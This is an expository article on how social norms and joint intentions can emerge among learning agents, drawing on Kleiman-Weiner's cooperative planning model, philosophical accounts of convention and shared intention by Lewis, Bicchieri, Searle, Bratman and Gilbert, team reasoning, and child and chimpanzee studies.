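# How social norms arise when agents learn both a strategy and how to carry it out, and what this shows about joint intentions in artificial agents

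## Two levels of choice, and what counts as a norm

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow, such as queuing at a counter or splitting a restaurant bill evenly among friends. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long asked how such patterns arise when nobody designs them. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence study this question by building agents, which are programs that choose actions, observe the results and adjust.

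Much of the formal work on cooperation uses games in which each player picks from a short list of labelled options, one of which is "cooperate". In everyday life, people also have to work out how to cooperate. Two people moving a table through a doorway must decide to move it together and work out who walks backwards. The first is a strategic choice, a high-level decision about how to treat another agent. The second is about low-level actions, the individual moves that carry out a strategy. How can a norm form when agents must learn both whether to cooperate and how to do it?

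### One dilemma in two forms

*Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) shows the two levels by presenting a social dilemma in two versions. The first is a payoff table for two players, Blue and Yellow, who choose at the same time. Blue's points come first in each cell.

| | Yellow cooperates | Yellow competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue cooperates** | 7, 7 | −1, 8 |
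| **Blue competes** | 8, −1 | 4, 4 |

Blue earns more by competing, whatever Yellow does. If Yellow cooperates, Blue gets 8 points instead of 7, and if Yellow competes, Blue gets 4 instead of −1. Yellow's payoffs are the same. If both reason this way, they get 4 points each, although they could have had 7 each by cooperating.

In the second version, each player moves a coloured circle around a small grid that contains goal squares in the players' colours. On every turn, both players simultaneously choose to step to an adjacent square (never diagonally) or stay put. A player loses one point for attempting a step, even if it fails, and nothing for staying. A square holds only one circle. If both players try to enter the same square, one of them is picked at random to get in, and both lose a point. A player cannot enter a square whose occupant stays there, and players cannot move through each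 other. A player who reaches a goal of their own colour earns ten points, and the round ends immediately. Both players can therefore score only if they reach their goals on the same turn.

The players on this grid choose between routes, and no move is labeled "cooperate". If both go around by the sides, each scores seven points, which is ten minus one for each of three steps. The middle route is shorter, and a player who gets through it in two steps scores eight points while the other only loses points for moving. If both head for the middle, they collide and only one of them scores. Timing also matters, because a player who arrives a turn early ends the round before the partner can score.

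The table and the grid match only loosely, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call them "conceptually related". When both players compete on the grid, one typically gets 8 points and the other −1 or −2. The average is 3.5 or 3 points per player, a little less than the 4 in the table. The grid also allows an effectively unlimited number of plans, because players can wait or take detours, though most are recognisably versions of one of the two strategies.

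Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for repeated dilemmas, cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous choice, so it depends on each choice being labeled as cooperative or not. Kleiman-Weiner, in *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, points out that such strategies are defined only within one specific game. An agent that has learned to pick the "cooperate" row of one table has learned nothing it could use in a slightly different game, and people rarely face the same situation twice. On the grid, the difficulty arises even within a single game, because a player has to judge whether the partner's steps amounted to cooperation before returning it.

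### How an agent plans, and how it reads another's plan

The grid is a stochastic game, in which players act over many steps and their joint actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. It is defined by the possible states, a starting state, the actions open to each player, a transition function, a utility function for each player and a discount rate. A state is the position of both circles. Each player has five actions (four directions and staying), which makes 25 joint actions per turn. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, including the chance result at a contested square, and the utility functions include the step penalties and the ten points for reaching a goal.

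A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, an agent has to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. It does this with a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, by multiplying a reward that lies t turns ahead by γ^t. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set γ to 0.9. Suppose a player ignores the partner and compares a two-step route with a three-step one. The short route loses a point now and gains 10 − 1 = 9 points on the next turn, so its discounted value is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The discounted value of the long route is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39. Without discounting, the totals would be 8 and 7, as in the payoff table.

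The action value, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best available action from then on. For a single planner it satisfies

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ U(s′, s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over whatever chance might bring.

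People make mistakes, so the agent does not always take the action with the highest Q. Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where β sets how strongly the agent favors actions with higher Q. Suppose two actions have values of 2.0 and 1.5. With β = 4, the setting in the 2016 study, the weights are e^8 ≈ 2981 and e^6 ≈ 403, so the agent picks the better action about 88% of the time. With β = 1 it does so 62% of the time, and with β = 0 it chooses at random. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the values. For the two routes above, the gap is 1.71, so with β = 4 the player would take the longer one about once in 900 choices. Two players who each plan alone in this way will nearly always meet in the middle.

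The same machinery also runs backwards. Inverse planning means inferring the goal or intention that best explains observed actions, on the assumption that the agent plans sensibly. The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(intention | actions) ∝ P(actions | intention) × P(intention)

Suppose Blue initially thinks Yellow is equally likely to have a cooperative or a competitive intention. Yellow then steps towards the side, which a cooperative planner would do with probability 0.9 and a competitive one with probability 0.3. Blue's belief that Yellow is cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A second step with the same probabilities raises it to 0.9. Softmax also matters here because it allows for planners' errors. If planners never erred, a single mistaken step would permanently rule out an intention.

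How much an action reveals about a player's intention depends on the game. If both players reach their goals in a game with no conflict of interest, they may have been lucky. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that in a social dilemma, joint success fits only a cooperative intention. People seem to infer such intentions quickly. Kleiman-Weiner reports that players could tell from one ambiguous move whether a partner meant to cooperate or compete.

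### Conventions and social norms

Conventions are closely related to norms, and the standard account of them comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts with coordination problems, in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one combination of choices would work. One of his examples is from Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade every local phone call was cut off after three minutes. If both people called back, they blocked each other, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller calls back, though a rule that the older person calls back would have worked almost as well.

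In Lewis's first definition, a regularity of behaviour in a recurrent coordination problem is a convention if everyone in the population conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. His fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, adds that there must be an alternative regularity that people would have been equally ready to follow together. It also requires common knowledge of these conditions, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Conventions start through precedent. A solution that worked once stands out the next time, and repeating it creates expectations that give people a reason to repeat it again. Conventions don't depend on punishment. Lewis notes that a driver who expected oncoming traffic to keep left would keep left too,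 "highway patrol or no highway patrol".

One of the grids in the 2016 study poses a coordination problem of this sort. The players can get past each other if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, and neither direction is better. If both players expect to go clockwise, and do, they have a convention in Lewis's sense.

The dilemma grid is harder because Blue's confidence that Yellow will go round by the side gives Blue a reason to cut through the middle. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), conventions by definition cannot inhibit behaviour that individuals otherwise favour. Something therefore has to change what the players want in the dilemma grid.

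Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, reserves the term "social norm" for these situations, where interests conflict but everyone could gain. She defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it when they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others might reward or punish them, but Bicchieri treats this as a variant of the normative expectation and not as a requirement for everyone.

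A norm reorders preferences. In the payoff table, a self-interested player ranks competing against a cooperator first, then mutual cooperation, then mutual competition, and cooperating alone last. Bicchieri's norm follower, who holds both expectations, ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual competition, then competing against a cooperator, and cooperating alone last. The best reply to cooperation is now cooperation, and the best reply to competition is still competition, so the dilemma has become a coordination game. It stays one only as long as the expectations last, and a norm follower who meets a defector may return to the original game.

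A social norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Their norm of reciprocity shaped what they did, but an observer would have counted few acts of reciprocity. Simulations that detect norms by counting how many agents conform can miss norms like this.

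Philosophers still disagree about what separates a convention from a norm. Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor object that Lewis describes what people do and leaves out what they should do. Lewis answered that someone who breaks a convention acts against their own preferences and other people's, so violators tend to attract disapproval. Gilbert replies that tending to become normative is not the same as being normative. Robert Sugden has a broader concept of convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts reciprocal cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as a convention even though the game is not a coordination problem. Steady cooperation on the dilemma grid would thus be a convention for Sugden but not for Lewis. Bicchieri would call it a social norm only if the players also believed that others expected it of them.

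Work on artificial agents also uses the word "norm" loosely. It can mean a stable habit of one pair, a convention of a population, or a rule backed by sanctions.

The "social norms" in the 2016 study are habits formed by a pair who play 30 rounds together. The model explains how each player comes to repeat what worked with the other. Lewis also allows conventions between two people, such as a pair who meet every week or two rowers who keep a rhythm for a few minutes. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) goes further and argues that a single person can form conventions to coordinate with themselves over time. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), however, regard the norms of familiar partners as "intensely personal" in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, and focus their theory on strangers who may never meet again.

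A convention belongs to a population, rather than to particular pairs, when players can switch partners and still coordinate at the first attempt. Many simulations use a simpler criterion. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) treats "convention" and "norm" as interchangeable and belongs to a line of work in which a norm has emerged once a sufficient fraction of agents follow it. Anagnou and Salge likewise define norms by behaviour in their work on language model agents. Such criteria are easy to apply, but they also count behaviour that does not depend on what others do. In Bicchieri's example, people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, and would do so whatever their neighbours wore.

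Rules backed by sanctions are closest to what social scientists usually mean by a norm. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, summarises this meaning as behaviour that a group collectively approves or disapproves of and enforces. Leibo and colleagues add that the sanctioning must itself be a convention among people who are mostly strangers.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn norms in this third sense. A newcomer enters a grid-world café or shop whose other occupants, all scripted, are subject to a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. A red X marks anyone who breaks it, and the newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. In later episodes on the same layout, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its task goals but finished the whole task without a violation only 55.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6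 Sol finished without a violation in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the rule, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. Evidently, a model can know how to carry out a task without knowing what the community permits. The experiment covers how a newcomer learns a norm but not how norms arise, because the designers wrote the rules and kept them fixed.

The start of this section defined a norm as a pattern that members follow and expect each other to follow. This definition is stricter than one based only on counting behaviour, but less strict than Bicchieri's conditions. A convention is a norm of following one solution when several would work.

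### Why joint intentions enter

Two separate learners must each adapt to a partner who is also adapting. If each chooses its best response, the action that serves it best given what it predicts the other will do, they end up with 4 points each in the dilemma. On the clockwise-or-anticlockwise grid, best responses give them no reason to prefer either direction. One proposed solution is for each agent to plan as "we". A joint intention is an intention that two or more agents share to do something together, and theories differ about what the sharing requires. In the version of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, each player imagines a group-agent, a single agent that controls both circles and pursues their combined interest, and then carries out its own part of the group-agent's plan. In the payoff table, the group-agent compares totals of 14 for mutual cooperation, 8 for mutual competition and 7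 for a mixture, and chooses cooperation. On the grid, it also finds the routes and the timing, but it cannot choose between clockwise and anticlockwise because they have the same total. Even agents that plan as "we" therefore need a norm to break the tie. It is less clear whether they need to plan as "we" at all, since two learners that merely repeat whatever earned them points might also settle on clockwise.

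## What a joint intention is

Whether two learners need to plan as "we" depends on what planning as "we" involves. Philosophers disagree about this, but many start from a contrast that John Searle drew. In one case, people sitting in various parts of a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. In the other, dancers in an outdoor ballet make exactly the same movements because the choreography brings them to that spot. Only the dancers are acting together. Since the movements are the same in both cases, Searle concludes that the difference lies in what the people intend.

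People can also adjust to each other without acting together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman borrows Margaret Gilbert's example of strangers on a crowded pavement, who make room for each other but are not walking together. Two players who avoid collisions on the dilemma grid may also just be making room for each other.

### Searle's we-intentions

In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), Searle argues that collective intentional behaviour is "a primitive phenomenon" that cannot be broken down into individual intentions. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had analysed a we-intention as an intention to do one's part, plus beliefs that the joint effort can succeed and that the other members believe so too. Searle gives a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells. The graduates of a business school all believe Adam Smith's theory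 that selfish conduct benefits everyone through an invisible hand. Each intends to pursue selfish interests as a way of doing their part to help humanity, and believes that the others will do the same. The graduates seem to fit the analysis, yet they are not cooperating. Adding "as part of our cooperation" to each graduate's intention would fix the problem only by assuming what the analysis was meant to explain.

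In Searle's account, each participant intends that "we" do A, and an intention to do one's own part derives from this. *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig 2007) discusses Searle's example of Jones and Smith making a hollandaise sauce, with Jones stirring while Smith pours. If Jones had merely noticed Smith pouring and taken the chance to stir, they would not be making the sauce together. Searle adds two constraints. First, only individuals have minds, so a joint intention cannot belong to a group mind. Second, what a person intends cannot depend on whether that person is right about the world, so someone can intend that "we" push a stalled car even if the supposed helper is only stretching before a run.

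Critics find this mysterious. Searle says the capacity is innate and irreducible and needs no collective consciousness, which Leo Zaibert, in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, considers "even if true, of not much help". *Searle and Collective Intentionality* traces the idea to a conflict between two of Searle's own claims, that collective intentions do not reduce to individual ones and that only individuals have intentions. Ludwig finds it unclear what state Jones is in when the intention in Jones's head has "we" as its subject, and suggests reading it as "I intend that we make the sauce". Searle defends his view by arguing that the alternatives either leave out cooperation or already presuppose it. Even so, he gives little guidance on how one person's we-intention must relate to another's. Two friends can each have a we-intention without sharing one, for example if one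 intends that "we" go to the beach this afternoon and the other intends that "we" spend it in the library.

### Bratman's interlocking plans

Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual plans. A plan to visit a sister in Boston next month is partial, because it leaves open how to get from the airport to her house. It sets problems to solve later, and it rules out options such as buying a ticket to Paris. A rational planner finds means to the planned end, keeps plans consistent and doesn't reconsider them without new information. According to Bratman, two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if they meet five conditions:

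1. Each intends that they travel there together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Someone who plans to throw the other into the boot of a car fails this condition.
3. Each intends that they do it through sub-plans that mesh, and by responding to each other along the way.
4. Each person's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
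5. All of this is largely out in the open.

Sub-plans mesh when they can all be carried out together. If two people both intend to paint the house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, their sub-plans do not mesh. The travellers may have different reasons for going. Their intentions may depend on each other because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs help boarding the plane, or because they exchanged promises. Cooperation then follows from ordinary rationality. If one traveller intends that both arrive and knows that the other can't manage the luggage, helping with it is a means to that end.

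David Velleman objected that people can intend only what is up to them to settle, and no one person settles what two people do. Bratman answers with the fourth condition. Since each intention persists if the other does, each traveller can be confident that continuing to intend the trip will lead to it.

The charge of circularity is that nobody can intend that "we travel together" without already having the idea of acting jointly. Bratman replies that "together" has a neutral sense, in which two people who happen to take the same plane travel together. The other conditions alone must then explain what makes an action joint. Butterfill's *Joint Action* shows why they matter with two strangers standing in the aisle of an aeroplane. Each correctly expects the other to stay put and intends that the two of them block the aisle. Two sisters who tacitly agree to block an aisle are acting jointly,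 but the strangers apparently are not.

Even the stronger conditions may be too permissive. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, test them on a game in which two people contest a resource. If both offer to share, each gets 2. If one demands everything and the other backs down, the first gets 3 and the other 0. If both demand everything, they fight and each gets −5. Suppose both know that the first player always demands and the second always backs down. Each choice is then a best response to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. Each player also intends the outcome partly because of what the other intends, so the core of Bratman's analysis seems to count this as a shared intention, even though one player is giving in to the other. Bratman's further conditions would exclude it. The players must be willing to help each other if a new problem arises,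 and they must respond to each other during the action, as duet singers do. He contrasts this with "pre-packaged cooperation", where the players fix their roles in advance and then carry them out without further interaction. Gold and Sugden think these conditions rely on an intuitive grasp of cooperation that itself needs analysis. The conditions are still useful for judging artificial agents, because an experimenter can disturb a task midway and see whether the partners adapt and help.

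### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert starts from what people who act together may demand of each other. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack gets so far ahead that Sue can't keep up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Gilbert infers from Sue's right to rebuke him that Jack has an obligation to her. The obligation comes from a joint commitment, which the parties make as a body and none can cancel alone, whereas a person can drop a personal decision at will. A joint commitment comes into force when all the parties have openly expressed their readiness to be committed together and this is common knowledge. The commitment is to act, as far as possible, like a single agent with the relevant intention.

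In Gilbert's account, two people can share an intention that neither personally has. Suppose two walkers agreed to climb to the top of a hill, and each has since privately decided to stop halfway. Gilbert holds that until they talk about it, they still jointly intend to reach the top. Under Bratman's conditions, they no longer share that intention, because neither walker personally has it.

Bratman accepts that shared intentions often bring obligations, but denies that they always do. He imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand's defenses of self-interest and insist that they owe each other nothing, yet can still play together by meshing their parts and responding to each other. He also asks whether people can owe each other anything when they plan something immoral together, or when one has coerced the other. Gilbert replies that these obligations are not moral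 ones. They are owed to particular partners, and can exist even when a person ought, all things considered, to break them. Many philosophers still find her claim that nobody may withdraw alone too strong, and some prefer a commitment that allows it. Critics also call her account circular, since expressing readiness to each other already looks like something people do together.

### What team reasoning adds to best response

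Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed theories of team reasoning, which focus on the reasoning that produces a joint intention rather than on the intention itself. The game of Hi-Lo, in which two players choose "high" or "low" without communicating, illustrates what these theories add.

| | Yellow chooses high | Yellow chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue chooses high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Blue chooses low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

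Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that virtually everyone chooses high. Best-response reasoning cannot explain why. If Blue thinks that Yellow will choose high with probability p, then high is worth 2p to Blue and low is worth 1 − p, so high is better when p is above one third. But Blue has no way to work out p, because Yellow has reason to choose high only if Blue is likely to, and Blue is in the same position. If each expected the other to choose low, both would have reason to choose low, and that expectation would also turn out to be correct.

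Gold and Colman reject setting p to one half for lack of evidence, which would favour high by making it worth 1 and low 0.5. If this argument worked, Yellow could predict Blue's choice and would choose high for certain, so p would not be one half. Concern for the partner does not give a reason to choose high either. If each player gives a weight of λ to their own payoff and 1 − λ to the other's, the table stays the same whatever the weight, because the two payoffs are equal in every cell.

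A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of actions and does their own part of it. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) say this reasoning requires common knowledge that every member identifies with the group and wants to maximise the same group payoff, and that one combination of actions is uniquely best by that measure. Each member then concludes, "I should choose my component." In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose high.

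Suppose both players in the previous section's dilemma want to maximize their average payoff. The average is 7 if both cooperate, 4 if both compete and 3.5 if they choose differently. Each player now does best by matching the other's choice, so the dilemma has become a version of Hi-Lo, and players who choose separately can still get stuck at 4. Gold and Sugden make this point with similar numbers. To reliably get 7, the players must choose as a group as well as want what is best for it.

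The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that a rational player of a true prisoner's dilemma must defect, and that anyone who prefers to cooperate has different payoffs and is playing another game. Gold and Sugden answer that the payoffs describe what players want as individuals, but a player who thinks as a member of a team pursues the team's aims. Bacharach treats how a player sees the game as a matter of framing, like seeing a drawing as a duck or a rabbit. Hi-Lo normally prompts people to think as "we", but the prisoner's dilemma does so less reliably. In one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiments, 40 to 50% of players typically cooperate.

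Bacharach's theory also covers uncertainty about the partner. Let each player independently think as "we" with probability ω, and otherwise compete. If those who think as "we" cooperate, the expected average payoff in the dilemma above is

7ω² + 3.5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 4(1 − ω)² = 4 − ω + 4ω²

If they compete instead, it is 4. Cooperation is thus the better rule for the team when ω is above one quarter.

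Team reasoning has two gaps that matter for artificial agents. Like the group-agent, it cannot break ties between equally good options. It also does not establish that an agent should identify with a group, and Gold and Colman think the problems with showing that rationality requires this probably cannot be overcome. A programmer can build the identification in, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do with their group-agent.

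Gold and Sugden propose that an intention is collective when team reasoning produced it. On this view, behaviour alone does not show that an agent has a joint intention, since an agent may choose high only because that choice has earned it points before.

### Less demanding accounts

Searle's and Bratman's accounts may both require abilities that simple minds lack. Butterfill presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: joint action helps children come to understand minds, all joint action involves shared intention, and one function of shared intention is to coordinate the partners' plans. If the second and third claims are true, children would need to understand minds before they could act jointly.

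Malinda Carpenter, a developmental psychologist, replies that one-year-olds already understand quite a bit about other people's goals and intentions. Bratman replies that the complex parts of an intention may be implicit and can show up in a person's readiness to help, or in an "oh darn it!" after failing to help. He also offers only sufficient conditions, so a joint intention could also rest on other psychological mechanisms. The evidence on children's planning is mixed. In one study that Butterfill quotes, three- and five-year-olds did not take another person's actions into account when planning their own, and seven-year-olds improved over the trials. In another, five-year-olds were already quite skilled at anticipating a partner.

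Butterfill starts from the collective goal, an outcome towards which several agents' actions are directed together, beyond any individual aims. Agents can have a collective goal without thinking about each other's intentions, as insects can when they raise a brood. Butterfill's *Coordinating Joint Action* treats a joint action as any event made up of two or more agents' actions, so the movements of a shoal would count if fish are agents.

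Intentions are also too coarse to explain how two people clink plastic beakers without spilling the wine. Some of this precision comes from the motor system, which prepares a person's movements and simulates those of others. When researchers asked pairs of people to jump and land at the same moment, some participants appeared to simulate their partner's jump and adjust their own. In rhythmic activities, people synchronize their movements, sometimes while trying not to. Butterfill suggests a trade-off in which such mechanisms are precise but work in few situations, whereas shared intentions are flexible but less precise. For very small-scale joint actions, Butterfill proposes that both partners' motor systems represent the same outcome and prepare for the actions of both. This account explains how two people can coordinate a low-level action, but not how they settle on a strategy or come to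 owe each other anything.

### Two formal theories of teamwork

Researchers in artificial intelligence needed definitions exact enough to program. In *On Acting Together* (1990), Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes define a joint persistent goal. Suppose two robots are carrying a crate to a loading dock because a lorry is waiting there. They have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that the crate is not there yet, mutually know that both want it there, and will each keep at least a weak goal of getting it there until they mutually believe that the task is finished, impossible or no longer worthwhile. A robot with a weak goal either pursues the task or, having privately learned that it is over, aims to make this mutually believed. A robot that learns the dock is closed must therefore try to tell its partner before putting down its end and leaving. To have a joint intention,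 the robots must also mutually believe throughout the action that they are doing it together.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, define shared plans in terms of members' individual intentions and mutual beliefs, without a special joint attitude. They distinguish intending to do something from intending that something be the case, such as that a teammate succeeds. A group has a full shared plan when its members agree on a complete recipe for an action and mutually believe that they all intend that the group perform it. For every step, some member or subgroup must have a plan to carry it out, and the others must intend that this member or subgroup succeed. Groups usually start with a partial shared plan, in which the recipe has gaps that the members are committed to filling.

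Grosz and Kraus are closer to Bratman, since they too build cooperation from individual intentions about what the group does. Like Gilbert's walkers, the robots in Levesque, Cohen and Nunes may not quietly drop out. But the robots can stop without permission, as long as they share what they have learned.

### Children and chimpanzees

Michael Tomasello, a comparative psychologist, made these philosophical ideas testable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out his distinction between joint and collective intentionality. Joint intentionality is the capacity of particular individuals to collaborate. Each has the goal of acting together, it is common ground between them that they share this goal, and each has a role. They may also make a joint commitment ("Want to X?" "Sure"), which entitles each to rebuke the other for not doing their part or not sharing the spoils fairly. Collective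 intentionality belongs to cultural groups, whose conventions let strangers coordinate and whose members enforce norms on one another. A habit that two players form over 30 rounds could involve joint intentionality, but not collective intentionality.

In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello (2006) examined whether children try to restart a joint activity when their partner suddenly stops. Children of 18 and 24 months and three young chimpanzees each took part in two problem-solving tasks and two social games with an adult, who stopped at a set point in each. All the children tried at least once to communicate with the adult to get them to resume. None of the chimpanzees ever did, and the social games did not interest the chimpanzees. The children may have wanted to restore a shared goal, or they may have wanted a useful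 helper back. A later study that Butterfill quotes found that 14-month-olds could take an object out of a cylinder when a partner pushed the cylinder up, but when they had to hold it up themselves, they often dropped it just as the partner reached in.

Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009), in *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments*, tested obligation more directly. In their first experiment, an adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or joined in unasked, and later stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to re-engage the adult or waited for her more often if there had been an agreement. The 24 two-year-olds made no such distinction. In the second experiment, the researchers tempted 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds to leave the game. The children acknowledged their leaving more often after an agreement, for instance by looking at the adult or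 handing over the toy. These results support Gilbert's claim that people treat a joint commitment as binding, at least from the age of three. Since the two-year-olds also played with the adult, the results do not show that acting together requires a joint commitment.

In *Collaboration Encourages Equal Sharing in Children but Not in Chimpanzees* (2011), Katharina Hamann and colleagues studied how partners share rewards. Each pair of children obtained four rewards, with three going to one child and one to the other. Three-year-olds evened out the split much more often when they had worked together for the rewards than when they had worked separately or had received the rewards without working. Chimpanzees let a partner have food equally often whether or not the two had collaborated.

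Group hunting by chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast is the hardest case for the claim that only humans act jointly. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, argues that the hunters meet Bratman's conditions. A chimpanzee may anticipate its role in driving prey towards another member of the group, so that individual plans mesh. Hannes Rakoczy and Tomasello classify such hunts as complex social coordination. They also argue that Searle attributes very sophisticated thinking to many social animals when he credits them with collective intentionality. Kaufmann replies that animals can represent each other's plans without language or concepts, and that chimpanzees may lack the motivation to collaborate rather than the ability. Experiments show that chimpanzees attend to a partner and know something about the partner's role, though they prefer to work alone when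 they can.

Kaufmann admits that a simpler explanation is possible, in which several animals pursue the same prey at the same time with different intentions. Researchers cannot settle this from footage of a hunt, just as a viewer could not distinguish the picnickers from the dancers on film. The experiments give some evidence that chimpanzees lack a sense of obligation, but the 2006 study tested only three chimpanzees, all working with a human. If hunting involves joint intentions, Bratman's account fits it better than Gilbert's.

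### Six conditions for judging models

The accounts give six conditions to check for in any model or experiment. Bratman's account uses the first five and makes the sixth optional. Gilbert's treats the sixth as central and does not require matching personal intentions. Butterfill's collective goals need only a weak form of the first, plus coordination. A model can therefore satisfy one account but not another. It also matters whether the agents learned a feature or a programmer supplied it.

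| Condition | What to look for | A case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Each agent aims at an outcome for the pair or group as well as for itself | Picnickers who run to the same shelter |
| Meshing plans | The agents' plans can all succeed together, and the agents revise them if they clash | Painters set on green and purple for the same house |
| Mutual responsiveness | Each adjusts to the other during the action and helps when something goes wrong | Partners who each carry out a role fixed in advance |
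| Persistence | Each carries on while the other does, and does not quit on reaching a private reward | A robot that drops its end of the crate and leaves |
| Common knowledge | Each knows that they share the goal, knows that the other knows it, and so on | Strangers who each expect the other to keep blocking the aisle |
| Obligations owed to the partner | Each treats the other as entitled to object to, or excuse, a failure to do one's part | A quartet whose members insist that they owe each other nothing |

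## A planner that chooses whether to cooperate and how

The planner that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built in 2016 chooses its moves in one of two modes. In the cooperative mode, an agent plans for both players as if a single agent controlled them, then carries out its own part. In the competitive mode, it predicts what the partner will do and picks the moves that are best for itself. At a higher level, the agent infers which mode the partner is using and decides which to use in return. It learns both how to treat the partner and which moves to expect.

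The design draws on the theories of teamwork by Levesque, Cohen and Nunes and by Grosz and Kraus. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say those theories are hard to use for quantitative predictions of behaviour because they do not represent uncertainty with probabilities. Newer multi-agent planning methods use probabilities, but they often become intractable over long sequences of moves and do not explicitly represent cooperation or competition.

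### Planning for both players

Since no move on the grid means "cooperate", the model needs a definition that works on any grid. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call an action cooperative if it is good for the group, meaning that it efficiently maximises the players' combined utility. The group-agent's utility is

U_G = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the two players' utilities and w is a number between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5 the players count equally, and at w = 0.6 player 1 counts for more. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, had already used a weighted "meta-player" of this kind, and the rules of the 2016 grids are theirs too.

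The group-agent controls both circles, so it can plan like a single agent that chooses a pair of moves each turn:

Q_G(s, a₁, a₂) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) [ U_G(s′, s, a₁, a₂) + γ max Q_G(s′, a₁′, a₂′) ]

This is the equation for a lone planner, with pairs of moves in place of single moves. The program solves it by value iteration: it starts from a guess about the value of every state and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The softmax rule then turns the values into a joint policy:

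π_G(s, a₁, a₂) ∝ e^(βQ_G(s, a₁, a₂))

The joint policy covers every state, including those that the players reach by mistake. If they collide, it already specifies how both should recover.

A player can move only one circle, however. To find its own policy, player 1 adds up the probabilities of all the joint actions that contain a given move of its own:

π₁(s, a₁) = Σ π_G(s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the partner's moves a₂. Player 2 does the same with player 1's moves. Each player's policy thus comes from a plan that also covers the partner's part, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare to Bratman's meshing sub-plans.

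The method solves the game of Hi-Lo, which best-response reasoning cannot. With equal weights, the group-agent values "both high" at 2, "both low" at 1 and a mismatch at 0. At β = 4, "both high" gets about 98% of the probability, so each player who sums out the other's choice also picks high about 98% of the time. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018), attributes this to the impartial standpoint that both players take, which lets them work out the same plan from what both know without guessing what the other expects. Two altruists who each wanted the highest total would still have to predict each other's choices.

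The players need to imagine the same group-agent. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, a 2021 paper that builds on this approach, notes that each agent may imagine a slightly different "we".

Even with identical group-agents, two players can fail to coordinate when several plans are equally good. Suppose the joint policy gives "both clockwise" and "both anticlockwise" a probability of one half each. Summing out the partner's move leaves each player with an even chance of going either way. The players then choose independently, so they match only half the time. The joint policy ruled out mismatches by correlating the two moves, and summing out the partner's move removes that correlation.

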